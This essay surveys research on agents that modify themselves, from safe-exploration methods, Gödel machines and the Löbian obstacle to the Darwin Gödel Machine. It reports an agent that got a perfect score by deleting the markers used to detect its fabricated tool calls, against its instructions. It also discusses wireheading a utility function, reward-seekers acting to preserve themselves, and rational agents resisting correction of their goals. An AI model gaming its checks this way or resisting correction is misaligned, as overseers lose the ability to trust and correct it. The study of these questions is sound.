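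The commenter's conclusion is too strong if AIXI can use V_V's hypotheses, in which a subroutine inside the environment takes over AIXI's actions. But the example still shows a gap in Xia's plan, because a long series of harmless tests can fit a wrong model just as well as a correct one.

Learning from partial destruction has a similar problem. In itaibn0's example, AIXI could learn from the loss of three of its four machines. In Bensinger's dialogue, however, Rob compares AIXI to people who believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it. Losing three machines is consistent with both the hypothesis that losing the fourth will end everything and the hypothesis that it will set AIXI free. The first is simpler because it applies one rule to all four machines, but AIXI can't test either without risking its last machine.

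### Whisky and gold

Leike and his co-authors also built a board for testing self-modification. The agent receives 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point at every step. A flask of whisky is on the way to the coin. Drinking it gives the agent 5 points but raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random 90 per cent of the time. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky.

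With four possible moves, a random choice is the preferred one a quarter of the time. A drunk agent therefore makes the move it prefers with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4, or about 33 per cent, and has less than a 1 in 250 chance of doing so five times in a row. At the exploration rate of 0.2 that the experimenters used before the drink, the chance of five in a row is about 44 per cent.

They compared two rules for learning from this. Both rules keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s. After each step they adjust the estimate, using the reward r that the agent has just received and the state s′ it has reached. Q-learning moves the estimate towards

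r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′ and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. Sarsa moves it towards

r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it chose that action at random.

Suppose the path through the whisky takes six steps and the path around it takes eight. Ignoring discounting and the sober agent's occasional random moves, going around is worth 50 − 8 = 42 points. Q-learning assumes that the agent will make the best move at every step after drinking, so it values the whisky path at 5 + 50 − 6 = 49, and the agent drinks. If a drunk agent needs 50 steps on average, that path is worth only 5 + 50 − 50 = 5. Sarsa learns this lower value because its estimates include the moves the agent actually makes while drunk.

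The results matched this reasoning. The experimenters trained Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, for a million steps in each run, and it drank the whisky. The same program with the Sarsa rule learned to avoid it. Seeing that it was drunk didn't help the Q-learner, because it still valued the drunk states as if it would play perfectly from then on. The experimenters also note that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if each update uses the rewards from three real steps instead of one. The difference therefore comes from how much the agent's estimates reflect its real behaviour. An agent that judges a self-modification by what an ideal version of itself would do afterwards makes much the same mistake as AIXI, which plans as if it will always pick the best action.

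Sarsa could learn this only because the harm never lasted. Every episode ends after at most 100 steps, and the next begins with the agent back at the start of the same board, sober but with its estimates intact. It can therefore drink in hundreds of episodes and still use what it learned from them in the next. If the first drink had raised the exploration rate permanently, Sarsa might have learned that drinking was a mistake, but it could never have acted on that knowledge while sober. If the whisky had crashed the program, it would have made no further updates.

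On another board in the set, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island, and touching the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step, the robot receives its distance from the nearest water. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to use the distance reading, which could have kept the robot dry from the start. The methods in the next part of the literature use this kind of information to avoid accidents from the start.

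### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safe exploration as keeping a way home. Someone may recall the agent at an unpredictable time T. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets home from where it is at time T) ≥ δ.

A helicopter's home is the landing pad, and the warehouse robot's could be the state in which the old program is running normally.

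The robot must be able to specify its return policy in advance. Suppose it has two backups and knows that exactly one is intact, but not which, and it can load only one. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50 per cent chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar example in which two roads might lead home and the agent doesn't know which is open.

They also warn against planning with an average of the possible worlds. Suppose the robot's restore command either always works or never works, with equal probability. A robot that plans with the average will treat each attempt as independent, with a 50 per cent chance of success, and calculate that at least one of ten attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 2^(−10), or 99.9 per cent. The real chance is 50 per cent, because if the first attempt fails, so will the other nine.

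Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every policy that meets the condition is safe according to the agent's beliefs, but the condition also rules out some safe policies. In one small example, it overestimated the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two.

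The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, where it could slide down a steep slope into a crater it couldn't climb out of. Each explorer's score was the amount of uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps. The explorer without a safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With a safety level of 0.98 the score was 7,680, with 0.90 it was 12,660, and with 0.70 it was 35,975. An explorer that planned with the average world did as badly as the unsafe one, even at a level of 0.98.

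Caution therefore helped the rover learn, because a rover stuck in a crater can't explore anything else. But it learned most when it was allowed up to a 30 per cent chance of being unable to return home, and hardly anyone would accept that risk for their only rover.

### Extending a region that is known to be safe

A second method works outwards from places that the agent already knows to be safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that every state has a safety value, which the agent can measure with some error when it is there. A state is safe if its value is at least a threshold h. They also assume that the value can't change by more than L per unit of distance. If the agent is confident that the value at a state s′ is at least l, it can certify any state s for which

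l − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two states.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the value at the starting point is at least 9, and the steepest possible slope is 3. At a distance of 3, the value can't be lower than 9 − 3 × 3 = 0, so the agent can certify every state up to that distance before visiting them. If it then goes to a point at distance 3 and finds a value of at least 6, it can certify states up to 2 units beyond that point. If it finds a value of only 0, it can't go any further in that direction.

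The algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent visit a certified state only if there is also a safe route to it and a safe route back. Among the states that meet these conditions and might help extend the region, the agent visits the one whose value is most uncertain. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent will with high probability never enter an unsafe state, and that it needs only a finite number of measurements to find essentially the whole region it could reach safely.

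The researchers tested SafeMDP in a simulation of the same part of Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a hill too steep for the rover and a crater it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that didn't require a way back got stuck early, and a version without the safety threshold eventually tried an unsafe move at the crater's edge. But the experiment was less strict than the theorem. The researchers tuned the terrain model to make the test work well, and they chose a confidence level meant to make each step safe on its own, so the risk could add up over the 525 steps of a run.

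The same idea already applies to some self-modification. According to Turchetta and colleagues, engineers used a related method to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) calls this method SafeOpt and describes SafeMDP as an extension of it. A controller setting is part of the aircraft's own control system. If a slightly higher value makes the aircraft wobble slightly more, engineers can see the wobble before the aircraft crashes. The warehouse robot could use such a method to raise the speed of its motors a little at a time.

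### Why small edits can have large effects

SafeMDP needs the slope L before it starts, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible without some such knowledge, for instance if the safety value can jump. Such jumps are common in programs. Suppose the robot measures distance by the number of characters it changes, and its present program has a safety value of 9. If changing one character can reduce the value to −1, then L must be at least 10. From a value of 9, SafeMDP can then certify only edits of up to 9/10 of a character. The smallest possible edit is one character, so the method would forbid every edit.

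A different measure of distance might help. The robot could let the new memory manager handle 1 per cent of all storage requests, then 2 per cent, and gradually increase its share. This would provide intermediate steps that a direct switch between managers lacks. Slow losses of speed or storage would show up while the old manager was still handling most requests. But if the new manager takes back storage that a vital routine still needs, a single request could crash the robot. If this happens in one of every 10,000 requests the new manager handles, the robot would crash after about a million total requests on average at a 1 per cent share, compared with 10,000 after a full switch. The gradual introduction gives an outside device more time to notice a problem, but the fault would still be fatal.

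The robot also has to be able to measure how safe each step is when it takes it. A memory manager that will crash the robot in a week may give perfect readings today. SafeMDP would treat those readings as evidence that the next step is safe too, and the robot might take six more steps before the first one crashes it.

Safe-region methods also assume that a step won't damage the data and programs they depend on. This holds for a rover, because driving over a ridge doesn't alter its measurements or its map. But an edit to the robot's memory manager could corrupt the safety readings, the estimate of L or the program that returns the robot to its old version, and the robot might then be unable to undo the edit. Safe-region methods are therefore most useful for changing parts they don't depend on, such as a motor or an arm.

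*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites later work that extends the approach to more complicated physical systems and to safety values that change over time. A robot whose parts wear out needs the second extension, because a motor speed that was safe last year may not be safe now.

### When one bad result ends the trials

An agent can draw the wrong lesson even from trials it survives. In *Following the Equator* (1897), Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and show that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, explain that this happens because a learner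 avoids what it wrongly believes to be bad, so it never gets the information that would correct the belief.

Suppose the robot can try a new kind of motor setting. A success saves it 10 minutes, and a failure loses it 20 minutes while it restores the old setting. It starts with the estimate it would have after seeing one failure in four trials, so it expects to save 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 minutes and makes the trial. If the trial fails, its estimate of the failure rate rises to 2/5. The expected saving from another trial is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 minutes, so a robot that considers only the next trial will never try again.

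If the true failure rate is only 10 per cent, each trial would save 7 minutes on average. But out of 1,000 such robots, about 100 will fail the first time and give up on the new settings for good. The opposite error corrects itself, because a robot that is lucky the first time with a bad setting will keep using it, collect failures and then stop. A robot that looked further ahead would try the new settings a few more times, but a long enough run of bad luck would make it give up too.

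This bias can appear even when the learner doesn't give up on an option completely. Denrell's (2024) *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* considers a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive and only once more if it is negative. The option's payoffs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average is −0.141 in expectation and negative in about 59 per cent of cases. This is because ten more samples shrink an early average of 1 to about 1/6, while one more sample shrinks an early average of −1 only to about −2/3. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows, but a cautious agent may never take that many.

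Correct reasoning doesn't remove the effect entirely. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average in this situation, but that most learners still underestimate the option when payoffs and priors are normally distributed. A minority overestimates it by enough to balance the average. Survivable failures therefore tend to leave most learners too fearful. Fatal risks have the opposite effect on survivors, who are too confident because the learners with the most relevant experience have died.

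According to Denrell and March, learners take up risky and new activities more often if they learn more slowly, learn less precisely or remember less reliably. They also become more likely to persist with options that really are bad. The robot could apply this finding by retrying a failed motor setting every few months. It shouldn't retry a memory manager that nearly destroyed it, so it would have to know which failures had been close to fatal.

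The hot stove effect also bears on Rob's objection that AIXI, once its trainers are gone, would return to the cliff to see whether the punishments still happen. An agent that stops going near the cliff after a few punishments would never find out that they had stopped, so it would stay away even when unsupervised. But the fear lasts only because the agent stops testing it, so the agent would also keep any fear its trainers taught it by mistake.

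## Judging a change by reasoning before making it

A memory manager that would crash the robot in its first second can't be tried in a milder form, but the robot could still work out from the code what would happen and reject it without running it. The philosopher Karl Popper described this advantage of reasoning as letting our hypotheses die in our stead. For example, someone who plans to cross a frozen lake but remembers that the ice was thin yesterday can give up the plan without risking a fall through the ice.

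The philosopher Daniel Dennett built on Popper's remark in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). His "Darwinian creatures" act as their genes dictate, and the badly designed ones die, like the fearless birds in the forest. "Skinnerian creatures", named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat those that bring rewards, which works as long as no early mistake kills them. "Popperian creatures" first try an action in a mental model of the world. Dennett pointed out that this model needs much correct information about the world, or the creature will choose no better than chance. If the action changes the creature itself, the model has to include the creature too.

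### Three ways to value a change to oneself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model of an agent that can choose to modify itself. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that names the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. An agent that names its current policy stays as it is. In a second version, the agent instead names a new utility function, which scores each history between 0 and 1, and then follows the best policy for that function.

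To value such an action, the agent needs to settle which utility function will score the future and which policy it expects to act in it. Let u and π be the present utility function and policy, let u′ and π′ be the ones that the action would install, and let h be the history once the agent has seen the action's result. The model compares three value functions:

- hedonistic: E[u′(h) + γ × V(h, π)]
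- ignorant: E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π)]
- realistic: E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π′)]

E is the average over what the agent expects to observe, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of following a policy from then on, calculated by the same rule.

Suppose the warehouse robot's utility is the share of parcels it delivers on time. Its current program scores 0.6 at every step, and γ is 0.9, so a steady score of u is worth u/(1 − 0.9), or 10u. The robot can keep its program, install a memory manager that will crash it, adopt a goal that scores every outcome as 1 (after which it will stop delivering parcels), or install a route planner that raises its score to 0.7. Each change takes effect at the next step, so the robot still delivers 60 per cent of its parcels on time during the current step.

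| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present program | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Install the faulty memory manager | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Adopt the goal that scores everything as 1 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Install the better route planner | 6 | 6 | 6.9 |

The hedonistic robot adopts the new goal because it judges the future by the goal it will have after the change. Everitt and his co-authors describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The program then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score.

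The ignorant robot is indifferent between all four options because it assumes that its present program will keep acting whatever it installs. If it breaks ties at random, it has a one-in-four chance of installing the fatal memory manager. Even a tiny immediate gain would also be enough to determine its choice. If a route past the furnace saved a second, the robot would take it, because it doesn't account for damage to its own circuits. Agents designed as if they were separate from the world, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense.

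Only the realistic robot avoids both bad changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any such agent's first policy is the best one by the realistic value function, then every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, judged by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Suppose the present policy is optimal and a new one would do worse after some observation that the agent considers possible. Keeping the present policy would then have a higher expected value, so the agent would not adopt the new one. Any policy it does adopt must therefore also be optimal, and the same argument applies to the next change.

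The theorem doesn't require designers to punish self-modification. An agent may still replace its program with a faster one that behaves the same way. But the theorem also implies that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified goal. It may also remove its own exploration routine, since trying inferior actions usually lowers its expected score. That would prevent some dangerous trials, but it could leave the agent with a permanently wrong model of the world.

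### The simpleton gambit

An agent can foresee exactly what a change will do to it and still choose to disable itself. An agent that maximises utility does this when it faces the simpleton gambit, an offer Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, the agent can get a larger reward than it could in any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything except some default action.

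Suppose the environment can read the warehouse robot's code and offers it a reward of 1 per step forever if it installs a program that only waits in the dock. If the robot cares only about reward, the offer is worth 10 and its present work is worth 6. A robot using the realistic value function would therefore accept, although the change is fatal by the definition used here.

If the robot is mistaken about the offer, it will wait in the dock and earn nothing. It should therefore accept only if the probability that the offer is genuine exceeds 60 per cent. The robot needs to know how the world will respond, and it can't learn this by inspecting the new program more closely, since the same program is the best possible choice in one world and a disaster in another. It also can't withdraw if it turns out to be wrong.

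The companion paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau (2011), studies agents that can alter their own inputs and can die, because the environment can both read and change their code. Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which respectively seek reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge. They find that under reasonable circumstances the reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. Once it can give itself the highest reward, only damage to its code can take that reward away. But an agent can have a strong wish to survive without knowing which edits would kill it.

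### How the agent knows what a change will do

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification does. When it selects a new policy, it knows how that policy would act after every possible history. They acknowledge this assumption and call for a version of the model in which the agent learns the consequences of its modifications. They also assume that modifications can affect what the agent observes only through its later actions. A faulty memory manager that corrupted the camera's pictures would violate this assumption.

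The realistic value function can handle uncertainty about a change, but the robot has to get the probabilities from somewhere else. For the better route planner, which would improve the robot's future by a sixth, the function gives the same threshold as the earlier rule, a crash risk of 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* imagined connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code. The commenter thought the agent would very probably replace itself with something useless, because it would start without a good model of self-modification. Any agent without detailed initial information about its environment would, in the commenter's view, have the same problem. The fully embedded agent in Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) would even have to discover which of its actions were self-modifications.

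Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes a way for an agent to learn about the effects of changes to itself. For each past action, the agent adds up the discounted utility it has received since. It enters these totals in its record as if they were observations and searches for the program that best explains the whole record, favoring short programs. That program predicts the total that each possible next action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

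This allows an agent to judge an improvement that it lacks the computing power to simulate. Hibbard cites a study that found that a chess program's rating depends in a roughly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches. Engineers can use this relationship to estimate the strength of a faster program before they build it. The warehouse robot could similarly use the results of its forty route planners to predict how well the next one will do. But its record can't contain a total for a change that killed it, so any prediction about a fatal memory manager must come from a pattern in milder cases or from other agents.

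Hibbard expects practical systems to rely on statistical confidence of this kind. Schmidhuber (2003) had set a much stricter standard in *Gödel Machines*, requiring a mathematical proof before every change.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber named his machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements in a formal system can refer to the system itself. The machine starts with a program in two parts. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning program, and the other searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite the memory that holds both parts, so it can eventually replace the proof searcher as well.

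The searcher starts from a list of axioms and runs many small programs that build proofs from them. Such a program can add an axiom to its proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or propose a piece of code that would rewrite the machine. The only instructions that add lines to a proof are ones that produce correct lines, so a program can't slip in a false step. The search continues until some program proves a statement of the form

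U(switch at time t) > U(don't switch at time t),

where U is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then checks that time t has not already passed, waits for it, and hands control to the new code. Until it finds such a proof, it leaves itself unchanged.

If the machine doesn't switch at time t, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already accounts for every better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this, and it states that if the axioms are consistent, the machine makes a change only when making it now is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The comparison also includes everything the new code will do later, including further rewrites. A change that improved the robot this week but led it to destroy itself next month would fail the test, provided the axioms described the danger correctly.

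Schmidhuber uses proofs to avoid a problem similar to that of the fatal trial. Fully testing a program meant to run for the machine's whole lifetime would take that whole lifetime, so the machine could test only one. Checking a finished proof is quick, and the machine is still running its old program when the check ends.

The axioms must describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what resources each action uses, and which inputs count as reward or punishment. They must also include the machine's own initial program. Schmidhuber shows that this is possible without circularity, because a program can print its own text. The remaining axioms state the goal, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and whatever the designers know about the environment, which can range from a set of possible probability distributions to a complete description of what will happen.

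The machine can add to this knowledge as it runs. A special instruction reads part of its memory, which may hold recent inputs, and adds the contents to a proof as a fact. The machine can also prove that an experiment is worth running and modify itself to run it. If the experiment could destroy the machine, the proof must first show that the risk is worth taking.

### How hard useful proofs are to find

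Some useful changes have short proofs. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this change would save more time over a long life than it takes to make. In another example, the machine controls an agent whose fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. The machine could prove that leaving now is better than staying, without planning the best route to the shop.

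Other useful changes have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what it computes. Schmidhuber replies that a real machine faces only a limited number of events in its life, so results about infinite classes of programs needn't apply to it. He adds that people usually don't know in advance whether a particular program has a provable improvement.

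Even when a proof exists, the search may take too long. The searcher gives each proof-building program w a starting probability P(w). In phase i, it runs every program whose probability is at least 2^(−i), for up to 2^i × P(w) steps each. Suppose the programming language has 64 equally likely instructions, and the program that would find the proof is 10 instructions long and needs 1,000 steps. Its probability is 64^(−10), or 2^(−60), so it first gets enough steps in phase 70. That phase can take up to 2^70 steps, or about 37,000 years at a billion steps per second.

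Schmidhuber calls this search optimal because its running time is at most a constant multiple of the best proof-building program's, however hard the problems become. Here the constant is about 2^60. If the designers had known what kind of proof to look for and given that program a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would finish in phase 20, which needs only about a million steps. So the machine needs both true axioms and prior knowledge of how to find proofs.

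Schmidhuber argues that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, people can't do much with it either. This seems too strong, since engineers install programs every day based on tests and experience, and the later Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with testing. But requiring a proof makes sense for a change that could be fatal, even if it means giving up many good changes.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

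The warehouse robot might be able to prove that a new memory manager produces the same results as the old one and never frees memory that is still in use. Approving a new version of the part that checks proofs is harder. Ideally, the robot would prove once that everything the new version accepts will be safe, without checking each of its future decisions. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to such a proof.

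Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the robot reasons. Löb's theorem states that

if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Suppose the successor also uses T and acts only when it has proved that its action is safe. To trust it, the robot wants to prove, for every action a, that if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe, so the robot gains nothing over checking the actions one at a time. If T could prove such a guarantee for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

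Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It arises even when the successor is no cleverer and has the same goals, so a robot that required this guarantee couldn't approve an exact copy of itself, or even its own operation tomorrow.

A robot can get around the obstacle by letting its successor use a weaker system. A stronger system can prove that a suitable weaker one is reliable, so a robot at level 100 can trust a successor at level 99, which can trust one at level 98. If the robot replaced its proof checker every week, it would run out of levels in less than two years. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore look for arrangements in which the levels never run out. In one, called parametric polymorphism, the robot reasons about an unspecified number of remaining levels, and its successor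 reasons about one fewer. Because neither fixes the number, every generation can use the same form of reasoning.

Too much trust causes a different failure, called the procrastination paradox. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss it in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a survey of how an agent could trust successors whose reasoning it can't follow in detail. Suppose the old memory manager has a slow leak, and the robot must install a repair at some point but gains a little by waiting. Tonight's version proves that tomorrow's version will either install the repair or make sure that a later version does, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the robot never installs the repair. A good solution has to let the robot trust its successors but stop it from postponing the work forever.

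Later researchers have made partial progress. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P" into HOL4, a program that checks proofs. They avoided Löb's theorem by assuming extra axioms about very large infinite sets, so the trust depends on stronger assumptions. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring certainty and, in the long run, comes to trust its own later estimates. But this long-run guarantee doesn't prevent a robot from approving a fatal change in its first week. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed trust in more powerful successors as an open problem.

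The obstacle matters less for the memory manager than for the proof checker. If the robot can prove that the new manager always gives the same results as the old one, it doesn't need to prove that its own reasoning is reliable in general.

Löb's theorem can also make an agent reject a harmless action. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars and searches for proofs about what each choice brings. Suppose it proves that if it takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0. It then takes the 5, which makes the claim about the 10 true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The program can prove that if both claims were provable, they would be true, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove them. In one version of the example, the program always takes the 5 if it searches long enough.

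A badly designed robot could reject a sound memory manager in the same way, by proving that if it installs the manager, it will earn nothing. More thought wouldn't correct the error. Demski and Garrabrant discuss making the agent take every action with some small probability, so that it eventually learns what the neglected actions do. But a robot that did this might install an untested memory manager, and that trial could be fatal.

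### Where the axioms come from

Kosoy's two worlds limit every method in which an agent reasons correctly from what it already knows. If all the robot's axioms are true in both worlds, so is everything it can prove. Draft a is unsafe in one world and draft b is unsafe in the other, so the robot can't prove that either is safe, however long it searches. It needs a further fact that holds in only one of the worlds, and must get it from its designers, its observations or another agent.

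The robot can judge changes that nobody has ever made if its facts are right, but reasoning from wrong facts can destroy it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. Similarly, the robot's axioms might state that its memory chips always keep what a program writes to them. If heat from the furnace sometimes changes a stored digit, the robot could validly prove from these axioms that a new memory manager is safe, then install it and crash.

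Schmidhuber suggests describing the hardware with probabilities, since all physical hardware makes errors. The robot could then prove that the new manager will work with a probability of, say, 99.9 per cent. But the proof would depend on an error rate that somebody had measured, and a rate measured somewhere cooler might not apply near a furnace.

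## Testing a change on a copy

If the robot's axioms are wrong about its memory chips, it can still find out what a new memory manager does by testing it on a copy of its program. The program can copy itself to another computer, install the new manager in the copy and give the copy some work. The other computer should be a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the copy can't move the robot's arms, overwrite its files or contact other machines. The original program measures how the copy performs, then either installs the new manager or keeps the old one.

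If the copy crashes, the original is still running and can record the crash. The robot's own logs could never contain that record.

### What the original still risks

Testing a change on a copy can show an agent which option is safe, which reasoning alone can't do in Kosoy's two worlds. Suppose again that the robot has two untested drafts and knows only that one is fatal. It runs draft a on a copy. If the copy crashes, draft b is safe, and if it doesn't, draft a is. Kosoy's agent can't do this because both its actions take effect in the real world. The test works only if whatever makes a draft fatal is also present on the test computer.

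Whether the robot has experimented on itself depends on whether "itself" includes a copy of its program. The running program isn't part of the trial and can't be destroyed by it. But the result is informative only because the copy has the same program, and the modification may be fatal to the copy, though the robot can replace it in minutes.

The original takes its own risk later, when it adopts the change. Suppose a draft is fatal with probability p, and a test exposes a fatal draft with probability c and never rejects a safe one. If the draft passes, the probability that it is fatal is

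p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. A 10 per cent improvement justifies at most that much risk, so the robot should install the draft only if its test exposes more than nine in ten fatal drafts.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice for programs built around language models. Even giving such a program more tools may not help, because a tool designed for one setting may confuse it in another. Their system tests each new version instead.

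It begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The language model never changes, so the agents can modify only the code around it.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to produce a new agent. The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents continue to a total of 200. The system discards agents that don't compile or can no longer edit code. It adds the rest to the archive, including those that score worse than their parents.

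A modification that leaves an agent unable to edit code is fatal, because the agent can then neither do its work nor correct the change. The search continues because a separate program stores the archive and selects parents, and the agents can't edit that program.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which programs must change existing Python projects. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which that run had not used, so its features were useful beyond the tests used to select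 them.

The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. A robot that could try changes only by adopting them would have had good reason to reject the changes that produced those ancestors. Copies let an agent explore such changes without adopting them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, one poor change made later improvements harder, and the system did worse.

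### A variant that removed the evidence against it

The researchers also used the loop to correct a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points.

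The highest possible score was 2. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached 2 after two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check found nothing wrong even though the fault was still there. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and report that agents exploited the score more often when those functions were visible.

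The checking functions were undamaged, but the check failed because it relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. The warehouse robot would have the same problem if it judged a new memory manager by crash reports that the manager itself writes.

### What the later systems changed

A high score doesn't guarantee that an agent will go on to modify itself well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey published in 2026, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine that accounts for this by guiding its search with a measure defined on clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a program that had the true value of this measure could, under reasonable assumptions, simulate the original Gödel machine. A real program can only estimate that value, because most of the possible descendants don't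 exist yet.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a handwritten procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agents edit that procedure too. Their agents improved at coding, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and some developed a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The evaluation stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

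*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that benchmark gains alone don't show that such systems are safe or that they improve outside the tested situations. The Polyglot result is some evidence of improvement on other programming tasks, but it has no bearing on safety.

### How flexible a learner can become

An agent that keeps choosing changes to itself by their results on limited data may become so flexible that it can fit any data. It then learns nothing from a good fit. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) works out when self-modification leads to this.

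Learning here means choosing a rule from a family of possible rules. The family is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever source the examples come from. Whether such a number exists depends on the family's capacity, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

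Their example uses polynomials. Suppose the robot uses one measurement x, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, to predict whether a draft will crash. It calculates a polynomial of degree d in x and predicts a crash if the result is negative.

With d = 0, the polynomial is a constant, so the robot makes the same prediction for every draft. It can label one example either way but can't give two examples different labels, so the capacity is 1. With d = 1, the polynomial is a straight line, which can change sign once. The robot can then label any two examples in all four ways but can't label three in a row as safe, crash, safe, so the capacity is 2. In general, a polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times but can take any chosen values at d + 1 points, so the capacity is d + 1.

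If the robot has results for 10 drafts, a polynomial of degree 9 can fit them perfectly. One could fit them just as well if coin tosses had decided the results, so the perfect fit is no evidence about the eleventh draft.

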